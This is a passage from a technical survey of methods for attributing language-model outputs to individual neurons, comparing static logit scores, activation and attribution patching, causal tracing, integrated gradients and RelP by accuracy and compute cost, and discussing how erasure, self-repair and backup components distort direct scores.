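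Arora and colleagues compared two ways of measuring connections between neurons, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. One measured a neuron's total influence on a later neuron, and the other blocked gradients through the feed-forward layers in between. They started from 1,000 neurons, kept the strongest connections, and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing connections. Blocking the gradients worked better, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections.

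This does not justify ignoring intermediate layers in a score that only links query neurons to value neurons, because such a score misses any route through an intermediate neuron. Their graph, by contrast, includes the intermediate neurons, so such a route appears as two separate connections, and measuring total influence would count it again. The test also removes neurons rather than connections, so it checks the connections only indirectly.

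The same study shows that gradients can find early neurons with no obvious link to the answer's wording. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the circuit had 257 neurons, some of them in the first seven layers and associated with Texas or places in it. When Arora and colleagues suppressed a "Texas" group, with one neuron in layer 6 and one in layer 21, the model named the capital of a different state.

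Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire trace which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output. They then group these "subcircuits" into modes, or roles that the neuron plays in different sets of contexts. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others, though a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The inner product $u_n \cdot v_q$ can't distinguish a neuron's modes, because it is the same on every prompt. But if most neurons have one main role, the fixed connections between them may be a decent first guide.

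### Questions that take two steps

Yu and colleagues used the query-value scheme to study why Llama2-7B fails on prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Among 568 such questions about people, the model favoured the correct answer ("Leopold") in 52.3% of cases and the intermediate person ("Maria") in 42.4%. In the failures, the query scores at the word "mother" were much higher. They argue that the later layers at "mother" already encode "Maria", and that when attention moves this information to the last position, it strengthens "Maria" more than "Leopold".

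Activation patching gave similar results, but only for whole layers, and the study doesn't ablate single query neurons. The researchers also added a trained component through which layer 6 takes input from higher layers. This raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on two-step questions from 11.5% to 47.8%. They compared the modified model with the original, so part of the gain may come simply from training on the task.

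Yang and colleagues used the scores to choose which layers to edit when changing a fact. Leaving the three top query layers unedited lowered accuracy on multi-step questions by 16.5% in GPT-J and 22.3% in Qwen3-8B, relative to the full method. Leaving just the two top value layers unedited lowered it more, by 26.9% and 40.5%. They don't report results for editing the same number of randomly chosen layers, which would show how much the scores contribute.

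## Gradient and intervention scores, and what each method costs

Yu and Ananiadou left gradient and causal methods out of their comparison because of the computation they require. Such methods often run the model forwards and backwards many times, so researchers have mostly applied them to components larger than neurons. But some gradient scores need only one backward pass for all neurons together, which is far less computation than the log-probability score requires if one follows its definition literally.

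### Changing an activation and rerunning the model

The simplest method is to ablate neurons one at a time, usually by setting each activation to zero. Activation patching uses the neuron's value on a second prompt in place of zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, and paired it with the same prompt about Beijing. To measure how much a neuron contributes to "Spain":

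1. Run the Beijing prompt and store the neuron's activation $m'$.
2. Run the Barcelona prompt and record the log-probability of "Spain".
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again with $m'$ in place of the neuron's own activation $m$, and record the change.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for activation patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, note that the term can also cover replacing activations with zeros or adding noise to them. They cite the argument that taking the replacement values from a second prompt limits each component to values it would really take on some input.

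The second prompt largely determines what the experiment measures. A neuron that promotes country names in general could have a high static score for "Spain", but its activation is probably similar for Barcelona and Beijing, so patching it changes almost nothing.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting the Barcelona activation into the Beijing run and checking whether "Spain" becomes more likely. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers this stronger evidence because it tests whether an activation is sufficient for the answer, not just whether it matters. The two directions can give opposite results. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "Spain", removing one from the Barcelona run has no effect, but inserting one into the Beijing run produces the answer. If the model needs both neurons, removing one prevents the answer, but inserting one has no effect.

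Causal tracing patches in this second direction but damages the prompt with noise, so it doesn't need a second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used three kinds of run on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, they stored all the internal vectors. Call the probability of "Seattle" $P$.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The probability falls to $P_*$.
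3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean vector, at one layer and one token position. The probability becomes $P_{*,\text{clean}}$.

The vector's score, called its indirect effect, is $P_{*,\text{clean}} - P_*$. The total effect, $P - P_*$, is the drop in the answer's probability caused by the noise, and doesn't refer to any one component. In GPT-2 XL, this drop averaged 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

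Meng and colleagues restored whole residual stream vectors and the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model has only 640 residual stream vectors to restore. The same prompt in Llama-7B has 7 million combinations of neuron and position, and restoring only one neuron would rarely recover much of a fact.

### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but removing a neuron can be a large change. Suppose the answer has only one competitor. Without the neuron, the answer's logit is 3 below the competitor's, and the neuron raises it by 8, so the answer's probability goes from 5% to 99%. At 99% the softmax is almost flat, so multiplying the slope there by the neuron's contribution of 8 gives an estimated effect of only 5 percentage points, when the true effect is 95.

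Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope over the whole way from zero to the actual activation. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the method to neurons in BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a text. If $P(a)$ is the answer's probability when the neuron's activation is $a$, the score of a neuron with activation $m$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = m\int_0^1 P'(\alpha m)\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{m}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,m\right).$$

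With 20 steps, the estimate in the example is 94 points.

For a single neuron, though, the integral is just $P(m) - P(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is the drop in $P$ from setting the activation to zero, which one can measure with a single rerun and no gradients. Integrated gradients save work only if one changes many neurons' activations together and computes all their gradients at once at each step.

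The equations in Dai and colleagues vary one neuron at a time, but their timings imply that they varied many together. They needed 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts, on a model with 36,864 neurons. Varying each neuron separately would take 6.6 million gradient evaluations per fact, or half a million per second to finish in that time. Varying all the neurons in a layer together takes 2,160.

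Changing neurons' activations together also changes what the score means. Suppose again that either of two neurons in a layer is enough to produce the answer, so that $P = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$ for activations $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. When both are 1, ablating either neuron alone has no effect. If both rise together from 0 to 1, the average slope for each is ½, so each gets half the credit. The scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the effect of removing them all, apart from the error from using 20 steps. This helps find groups of neurons that can substitute for each other, which single ablations miss.

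Dai and colleagues then filtered the list, keeping the neurons that scored at least 20% as much as the top one for each prompt about a fact. From these, they selected the neurons shared by enough of the fact's prompts, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it until facts had two to five neurons on average. Differently worded prompts should share the neurons that express the fact but not the ones that respond to the wording. They called the remaining neurons *knowledge neurons*, a name that later researchers dispute.

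In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues studied models that rank search results. They chose a neuron version of integrated gradients over patching, which they considered too hard to scale across three models and many datasets. They note that integrated gradients gives each neuron's importance but not its role.

### Attribution patching

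Attribution patching estimates all the patches at once. It treats the model as linear near the original run, so the effect of replacing $m$ with $m'$ is the difference between the activations times the slope:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (m' - m)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is whatever one measures, such as the answer's log-probability. One runs both prompts, then does a single backward pass on the prompt one is patching into. The backward pass gives the slope for every neuron at every position, and what remains is one subtraction and one multiplication for each.

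Nanda calculated how much faster attribution patching is than patching attention heads one at a time in GPT-2 XL. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs, because a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass. That makes it 30,000 times faster. For the same model's 307,200 neurons, it is about 7.7 million times faster.

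Nanda expected the approximation to fail for large components such as the whole residual stream but to work for small ones such as head outputs, and neurons are smaller still. Kramár and colleagues agree that small components tend to be more linear, but they identify two ways the method can miss an important one. The first is saturation, as in the example above, where the slope is nearly zero although a large change would matter. The second is cancellation, where a neuron's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly offset each other. If these effects are +1.00 and −0.90, they sum to 0.10, and an error of about 10% in estimating the second can make the neuron appear to do nothing.

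They reduce cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. This takes 32 backward passes for a 32-layer model, or about half that with intermediate results reused. When there are many prompt pairs to average over, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons, because the cancellations tend to differ from pair to pair.

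The plain gradient method can score individual neurons even in large models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used it to score every feed-forward neuron in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks ranging from arithmetic to social reasoning. They then checked the top 0.1% of neurons for each task by replacing their activations.

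### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) has the same structure as attribution patching but replaces the slope with a different coefficient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took these coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that starts from the output and divides it among the components that produced it, layer by layer. In practice, one runs the model normally and changes a few rules in the backward pass, including the three that the R-lens also uses:

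| Part of the model | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the scale $s$ as a constant |
| Activation function (GELU, Swish) | Treat the factor that multiplies the input as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product in a gated neuron | Halve the gradient through each side |
| Linear layers | Use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that suppresses noise |

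Swish shows why the coefficients can be better than slopes. It maps an input of −1 to −0.27, but its slope there is only 0.07, so slope times input gives −0.07, about a quarter of the output. Swish multiplies this input by 0.27, and treating that factor as a constant gives −0.27, the whole output. If every nonlinear step is handled this way and there are no bias terms, the scores at each layer add up to the same total, a property called conservation.

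But the coefficients are no longer true slopes, because the attention weights are treated as constants. The score therefore omits a neuron's role in making a head attend to "France", even if the model couldn't answer without it. How much this matters probably depends on the task. The Jacobian lens also uses averaged slopes, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that its qualitative results were robust to freezing the attention weights.

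Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the outputs of whole layers and on learned features, and found that it matched activation patching better than ordinary slopes did. They compared two prompts, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP at about the same time, applied it to single neurons. They also tested a version that needs only one prompt because it multiplies the coefficient by $m$ instead of $m' - m$, which amounts to comparing the neuron with zero.

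### One formula for most of the scores

These methods look quite different from adding a neuron to the stream and applying the logit lens, but to a first approximation they differ in only a few places. With the scale $s$ fixed, the lens's log-probability for the answer $w$ is

$$\log p(w \mid x) = \frac{e_w\cdot x}{s} - \log\sum_u \exp\!\left(\frac{e_u \cdot x}{s}\right).$$

Its gradient with respect to $x$ is

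$$g(x) = \frac{1}{s}\Big(e_w - \sum_u p(u\mid x)\,e_u\Big).$$

The sum in the brackets is the average row of the unembedding, weighted by the probabilities that the lens currently gives. So $g$ points away from what the lens already predicts and towards the answer. For a neuron that changes the stream only slightly,

$$\mathrm{Imp}(mv) \approx mv \cdot g(x).$$

In Yu and Ananiadou's four-token example, the neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits scores 1.94 by this approximation and 1.81 exactly. Doubling its activation raises these scores to 3.87 and 3.00. The approximation can only overestimate, because log-probability is a concave function of the logits. These contributions are very large for one neuron. For a neuron that adds 0.25 to the logit of an answer with 20% probability, the two scores are 0.200 and 0.195. The highest-scoring feed-forward neuron for "Paris" in Llama-7B reached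 0.25, so the approximation should be very good for almost all real neurons.

Now compare this with the gradient of the model's actual output. A nudge to the neuron's activation moves the final vector $h^L$ by $J^l v$, where the Jacobian $J^l$ includes the reactions of all later layers. Activation times gradient is therefore

$$m\,\frac{\partial \log P(w)}{\partial m} = m\,(J^{l} v)\cdot g(h^{L}).$$

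The scale in the final normalisation is again fixed. The static score replaces $J^l$ with the identity matrix, which leaves out the later layers. It also replaces $g(h^L)$ with $g(x)$, so it compares the answer with the tokens that are likely under the lens at the neuron's own layer. The gradient compares the answer with the tokens that are likely in the real output, and uses the same comparison for every neuron.

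This second difference also affects saturation. If the model ends up 95% sure of "Paris", the gradient of its log-probability is small for every neuron that promotes only "Paris", because the log-probability can barely rise further. The static score of a neuron in layer 17 doesn't shrink if the lens still gives "Paris" a low probability at that layer. However, scaling all the gradients down by the same factor doesn't change their order, and measuring a difference between two logits avoids the problem.

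Most of the other methods fit the same pattern. Each multiplies a change in activation by the neuron's output vector, carries the result to the output in some way, and compares the answer with something:

| Method | Change in activation | How later layers enter | What the answer competes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | $m$ | Not at all ($J = I$) | Nothing |
| Log-probability increase | $m$ | Not at all ($J = I$) | Likely tokens under the lens at that layer |
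| Score with the Jacobian lens | $m$ | Jacobian averaged over many texts | Either choice is possible |
| Activation times gradient | $m$ | Jacobian for this prompt | Likely tokens in the real output |
| Attribution patching | $m' - m$ | Jacobian for this prompt | Depends on the chosen measure |
| RelP | $m$ or $m' - m$ | Jacobian with frozen nonlinear steps | Depends on the chosen measure |
| Integrated gradients | $m$, in small steps | Slopes averaged along the path | Likely tokens at each step |
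| Ablation and activation patching | $-m$ or $m' - m$, all at once | Full rerun, no approximation | Depends on the chosen measure |

(Ablation removes the neuron's contribution, so its sign is the reverse of the others'.)

In the last feed-forward layer, the Jacobian is the identity, so RelP and direct logit attribution give identical results there when the target is a single logit and the baseline is zero. In earlier layers, RelP also includes the contributions that pass through later layers. One can therefore think of RelP as direct logit attribution extended to indirect paths, with the attention weights held fixed.

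For a neuron at the "France" position, which has no direct effect, the Jacobian covers the path from there to the last position, including the attention heads in between.

### An exact split in probability

None of the neuron scores so far adds up exactly to the answer's probability, except for integrated gradients within one layer. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, gives a split over layers that does. It starts from a baseline vector (the average of the stream over the prompt's positions) and draws a path through the stream at each chosen layer, ending at the final vector. It then integrates the gradient of the logit-lens probability along the path and assigns each stretch to the layer where it ends. Each integral equals the difference between the probabilities at its two ends, so

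$$\sum_{j}\big[p(w\mid h^{L_j}) - p(w\mid h^{L_{j-1}})\big] = p(w \mid h^{\text{final}}) - p(w\mid h^{\text{base}}).$$

All the intermediate terms cancel. Applying the lens at each layer and subtracting keeps the normalisation and the softmax in the calculation and requires no backward pass.

Nguyen's example is Llama-3.2-1B answering that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, which the model splits into the tokens "H" and "anoi". For "anoi", layer 16 accounts for 0.59 of a final probability of almost 1, and layers 14 and 15 account for 0.18 and 0.19. A layer's score can be negative, as when layer 14 lowers the probability of "capital" by 0.08. The scores also depend on the choice of layers, because each layer's score includes the change from any layers skipped just before it.

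Despite the method's name, integrating doesn't change the result. A layer's score is the rise in logit-lens probability from the previous layer, which is Yu and Ananiadou's probability increase applied to whole layers, so it also tends to give most of the credit to late layers. The score leaves out effects through later layers, which Nguyen describes as the trade-off for an exact sum. Nguyen proposes testing the method by ablating the layers it identifies, but doesn't report results.

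IG-Lens doesn't score neurons, but integrating would be useful if it did. Suppose one adds all of a feed-forward layer's neurons to the stream gradually, in equal proportion. Neuron $k$ can then get the score

$$m_k v_k \cdot \int_0^1 g(x + \alpha F^{l})\,d\alpha .$$

Since the neurons' contributions add up to $F^l$, these scores add up exactly to the layer's log-probability increase (ignoring any bias vector). That would remove the mismatch between Yu and Ananiadou's totals for neurons and for whole layers. The scores would still be static, with no gradient through the later layers, and there would still be large positive and negative scores.

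### The costs for Llama-7B

A prompt of 20 tokens makes it easy to compare costs. Llama-7B has about 6.7 billion weights. The model only looks up the 0.13 billion in its input embedding table, and uses each of the others for one multiplication and one addition per token. One forward pass therefore takes about

$$2 \times 6.6\times10^{9} \times 20 \approx 2.6\times 10^{11}$$

operations. (Counting the embedding table as well gives 2.7.) Attention between 20 tokens adds less than 0.1%. I/O and memory can matter as much as arithmetic on real hardware, but the operation count is a reasonable first guide.

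**Direct logit attribution** needs one inner product of 4,096 numbers for each of the 352,256 neurons. That is 2.9 billion operations, or about 1% of a pass.

**The log-probability increase** is much more expensive if one applies the lens separately for each neuron. Each application multiplies a vector by the 32,000 rows of the unembedding, which takes 262 million operations. Doing so for every neuron takes $9.2\times10^{13}$, or about 350 passes. There are two ways to avoid this:

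- One can calculate every neuron's readout in advance and store it. The table has 11.3 billion entries and takes up 22.5 GB at two bytes each, which is more than the model's own weights (about 13.5 GB). Each new prompt then takes only about 20% of a pass on top of the ordinary run, though reading such a large table from memory will probably make it slower than that suggests. Building the table costs the same 350 passes, but only once.
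- One can use the first-order formula. It needs the vector $g(x)$ once per layer, then one inner product per neuron. Altogether this adds about 7% of a pass and needs no table. Correcting $g(x)$ with the Jacobian lens adds another 0.4%, if someone has already fitted the lens.

The exactly additive score from the previous section, with 20 steps per layer, would add about 1.3 passes.

**A gradient score** takes one forward and one backward pass, which Nanda estimates is about as much compute as three forward passes. About half the work of a normal backward pass computes weight gradients, which attribution doesn't use, so an implementation that skips them needs closer to two forward passes' worth. Attribution patching needs another forward pass for the second prompt.

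**Integrated gradients**, with 20 steps for each of the 32 layers, takes 640 forward and 640 backward passes, about as much compute as 1,900 forward passes. Moving all the layers together in ten steps would take only about as much as 30 forward passes.

**Ablating each neuron** takes 352,256 passes for the last position alone, and about 7 million for all 20 positions.

However, the comparison so far is unfair to gradients and ablation. The static scores cover only neurons at the last position, and changing one of those neurons can't affect any earlier position. One can therefore keep the results for the first 19 tokens and recompute only the last one. An ablation or a step of integrated gradients also doesn't need to recompute earlier layers. This makes a big difference:

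| Method | Passes, done the simple way | Passes for last-position neurons, reusing earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Log-probability increase, first-order formula | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Log-probability increase, stored table | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Log-probability increase, full softmax per neuron | 350 | 350 |
| Activation times gradient, or RelP compared with zero | 3 | 1.1 |
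| Attribution patching | 4 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients, layer by layer, 20 steps | 1,900 | 50 |
| Ablating each neuron | 352,256 | 8,700 |

All the figures include the ordinary forward pass that every method needs. For the same set of neurons, a gradient adds about 10% to that pass and the log-probability score adds at least 7%, a difference too small to matter. The three-pass version of the gradient covers the neurons at every position, including those above "France", which a direct static score leaves out.

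Exhaustive ablation can be feasible for short prompts and smaller models. A processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, which is realistic for a data-centre GPU, would take about 16 minutes per prompt the simple way and 23 seconds with reuse. The 3,141 Llama-7B sentences in Yu and Ananiadou's dataset would take 34 days or 20 hours, respectively. Longer prompts and larger models require much more computation. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

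Ablating every neuron is usually unnecessary. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, then patch the neurons with the highest estimates one at a time. Checking the top 100 takes at most 100 passes. These checks catch neurons that scored highly by mistake, but not important ones that the filter missed. To estimate how large any missed effect could be, they patch random subsets of the remaining components. A static score could also serve as the filter, provided it doesn't miss too many neurons that act indirectly.

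### Where static scoring keeps an advantage

Static scoring takes much less compute than ablation, and much less than integrated gradients as Dai and colleagues used them. It doesn't save nearly as much compared with a single gradient pass, so there has to be another reason to choose it over that method.

Static attribution has an advantage over patching because it doesn't need a second prompt, but the version of RelP that compares neurons with zero doesn't need one either. Avoiding a second prompt matters for ordinary text, where it is often unclear what that prompt should be. Arora and colleagues make the same point about real-world data, where researchers may have no hypothesis to use in building prompt pairs.

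Memory matters more, because a backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which by a rough count take 5 MB per token in Llama-7B. That is 100 MB for a 20-token prompt, but 50 GB for one of 10,000 tokens. Recomputing results when they are needed can reduce this. For last-position neurons the problem mostly disappears, because the backward pass runs through one token and uses only the attention keys and values that the model already stores when it generates text.

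Probably the most common practical reason to prefer a static score is that the software running the model can't compute gradients. Programs that serve models often run only forward passes, and many of the fast routines for quantised models (whose weights are stored at low precision) have no backward version. Some fine-tuning methods do compute gradients through frozen quantised weights, but this usually means loading the model in different software. A static score needs only the activations and a copy of the output vectors and the unembedding.

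Direct logit attribution also takes much less computation than gradients when monitoring a model continuously for a fixed set of words. The inner products $e_w \cdot v$ never change, so they can be stored, which takes 70 MB for 100 words. Each new token then takes 35 million multiplications, about 0.5% of the number needed to generate it. A gradient for just one of the words would double or triple the computation needed to generate the token. The log-probability score lacks this advantage because it requires the lens's probabilities at all 32 layers for every token. Even the first-order formula would add about 150% to the computation, roughly as much as a gradient.

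## When a neuron's direct effect misleads

A neuron's direct effect leaves out how later layers respond to its output. They may cancel that output, or they may promote the answer in response to it, even if the neuron doesn't promote the answer directly. In either case, the direct score misrepresents the effect of removing the neuron.

Take a neuron A in a middle layer and a neuron B in a later one, and suppose everything else gives "Paris" a logit of 5. A has an activation of 4, and its output vector has an inner product of 0.5 with B's input vector, so A raises B's activation by 2. (Ignore normalisation for now.)

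First, suppose the inner product with the unembedding row for "Paris" is 0.5 for A's output vector and −1 for B's. A adds $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ to the logit and B subtracts 2, so the logit stays at 5. Without A, B is inactive and the logit is still 5, so A has a direct effect of +2 and a total effect of 0.

Now suppose A's output vector has no component along "Paris" and B's has an inner product of +1. The logit is 7 with A and 5 without it, so A has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of +2.

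There is another way to get a direct effect of +2 and a total effect of 0. B could be a backup, which stays inactive while A is working and adds 2 when A is gone:

| Role of B | A adds | B adds | Logit | Logit without A | Logit without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 2 | −2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Relay | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Backup | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Ablating A alone gives the same result for the eraser and the backup. With the eraser, A's push towards "Paris" never reaches the output, so the direct score overstates A's role. With the backup, however, A did supply 2 of the 7 units, so the ablation understates its role.

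The category of query neurons was meant to cover relays, and scoring these neurons separately is a partial remedy. Relays are common early in a model. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla language model had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect.

### Erasure

The best-documented eraser is in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak and colleagues tracked how much of each component's output was still in the residual stream at later layers. They used the projection ratio,

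$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

where $b$ is what the component wrote and $a$ is the stream. For example, if a head writes $(2, 0)$ and the stream is $(2, 3)$, the ratio is 1 and the output is fully present. If a later component adds $(-1.8, 1)$, the ratio falls to 0.1.

The ratio for L0H2, an attention head in the first layer, was about 1 until the third layer's attention reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they typically removed 91% of its output. When L0H2's output was subtracted from these heads' input, to check that they were reacting to it, the ratio stayed at 0.91.

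Direct logit attribution credits L0H2 with a contribution that the model mostly erases. On ordinary text, L0H2's contribution to the difference between the top two logits had a correlation of −0.70 with the contribution from the erasing. On average, the erasing cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

The researchers then looked for tokens whose unembedding rows line up with L0H2's output, and wrote prompts for which those tokens are the natural continuation:

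| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a method in a Python class | "__" | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

Direct logit attribution suggests that L0H2 helps with all four. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its measured contribution hardly changed. The head writes towards "bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. The other heads that scored high on these prompts lost much of their contribution in the same test.

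This test shows that L0H2 doesn't compute the answer from the prompt, which is a separate problem from erasure. A constant push towards "bottom" would still have a real effect if it reached the output. The test is useful for static scores in general because it needs only forward passes. If a neuron scores just as high for "Paris" on prompts about other subjects, it can't explain why the model answered "Paris" on this one.

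GELU-4L is tiny and the finding concerns one head, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found partial erasure in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. The cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the stream averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. Feed-forward layers did most of the removing. When the researchers doubled a layer's output in the stream, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the layers do seem to react to each other.

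The average of a fifth is harder to tolerate because it doesn't apply evenly. Patrawala and colleagues took the 50 directions along which a layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance, and calculated how the next layer responds to a small nudge along each one. For many directions the response was about −1, which cancels the nudge, and for others it was about +0.5, which strengthens it. Direct logit attribution counts a neuron's effect at 100% in both cases, although after one layer almost none of it remains in the first case and about 150% in the second.

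A Jacobian lens should correct for erasure as regular as L0H2's, because it averages the later layers' responses over many texts. It would work less well if the erasure depended on the prompt, as Patrawala and colleagues suspect it often does. In their example, one layer might promote "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as candidates for part of a long number, and the next might remove the wrong ones. Patrawala and colleagues haven't tested this idea. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it may not affect Yu and Ananiadou's results on GPT2-large.

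### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggests. They tested 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts. They had expected more damage than the direct effect suggests, since ablation also deprives later layers of information.

When the researchers ablated a layer, later layers compensated. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top prediction's logit also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer with a direct effect of 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a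 network during training, can't explain this because the model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

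Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, and the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablation. This variation is a bigger problem for direct scores than a steady 70% repair would be, because shrinking every effect by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking.

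Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, which scales up the shorter vector that usually remains. If the scale falls from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes $s/s'$ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change in scale offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Setting a head's output to zero shrank the scale more reliably than replacing it with the head's output on other text. Yu and Ananiadou also set neurons to zero in their ablation test.

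Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in direct logit attribution. For each head in GPT-2 small, they compared the usual frozen-scale contribution with the change in the final logit when they subtracted the head's output and let the scale adjust. The typical error was 49% of the typical change. The error was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work without normalisation.

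This error is proportionally no smaller for a single neuron, since halving a small contribution also roughly halves its effect on the scale. But much of it cancels in the difference between two tokens' logits. In the example, the rescaling would raise a rival token's logit of 13 by 0.26 and the correct token's logit by 0.30, so the difference between them would change by only 0.04.

The rest of the compensation comes from later attention heads and neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head also removes that reaction, so it lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure" and count it as self-repair, although the neuron has repaired nothing and only stopped erasing, as in the first row of the table. A few neurons often account for much of the anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer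 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In Pythia-160M, different neurons did this on different prompts, so one can't correct for them with a fixed list.

### Finding hidden backups

An ablation can also activate a real backup. The standard example is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

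Gong and colleagues look for backups as follows:

1. Ablate a candidate head in the normal model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known set of important heads $S$.
3. Ablate the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first change from the second.

In symbols, the score of a candidate $u$ is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u),$$

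where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the normal model, and $\delta z_{u\mid S}$ is the change when $S$ is already missing. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over prompts. It ignores any shift that all logits share. In the toy example, with A as the known set, B scores above zero as a backup because it starts to matter when A is gone. As an eraser it scores below zero, because without A there is nothing to erase.

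On the "Mary" task, this score ranks a backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score measured only on the normal model. The result depends on removing the right heads. Removing other sets of three that did similar damage gave 40%, which is worse than chance. To check that the backups matter, the researchers removed the three main heads and held the documented backups at their normal outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

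They also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score based only on those three numbers can tell them apart. Static scores have the same problem, because a neuron with zero activation has a direct contribution of zero. The neuron's readout could still show that it would promote "Mary" if it were active, but the same is probably true of a great many inactive neurons.

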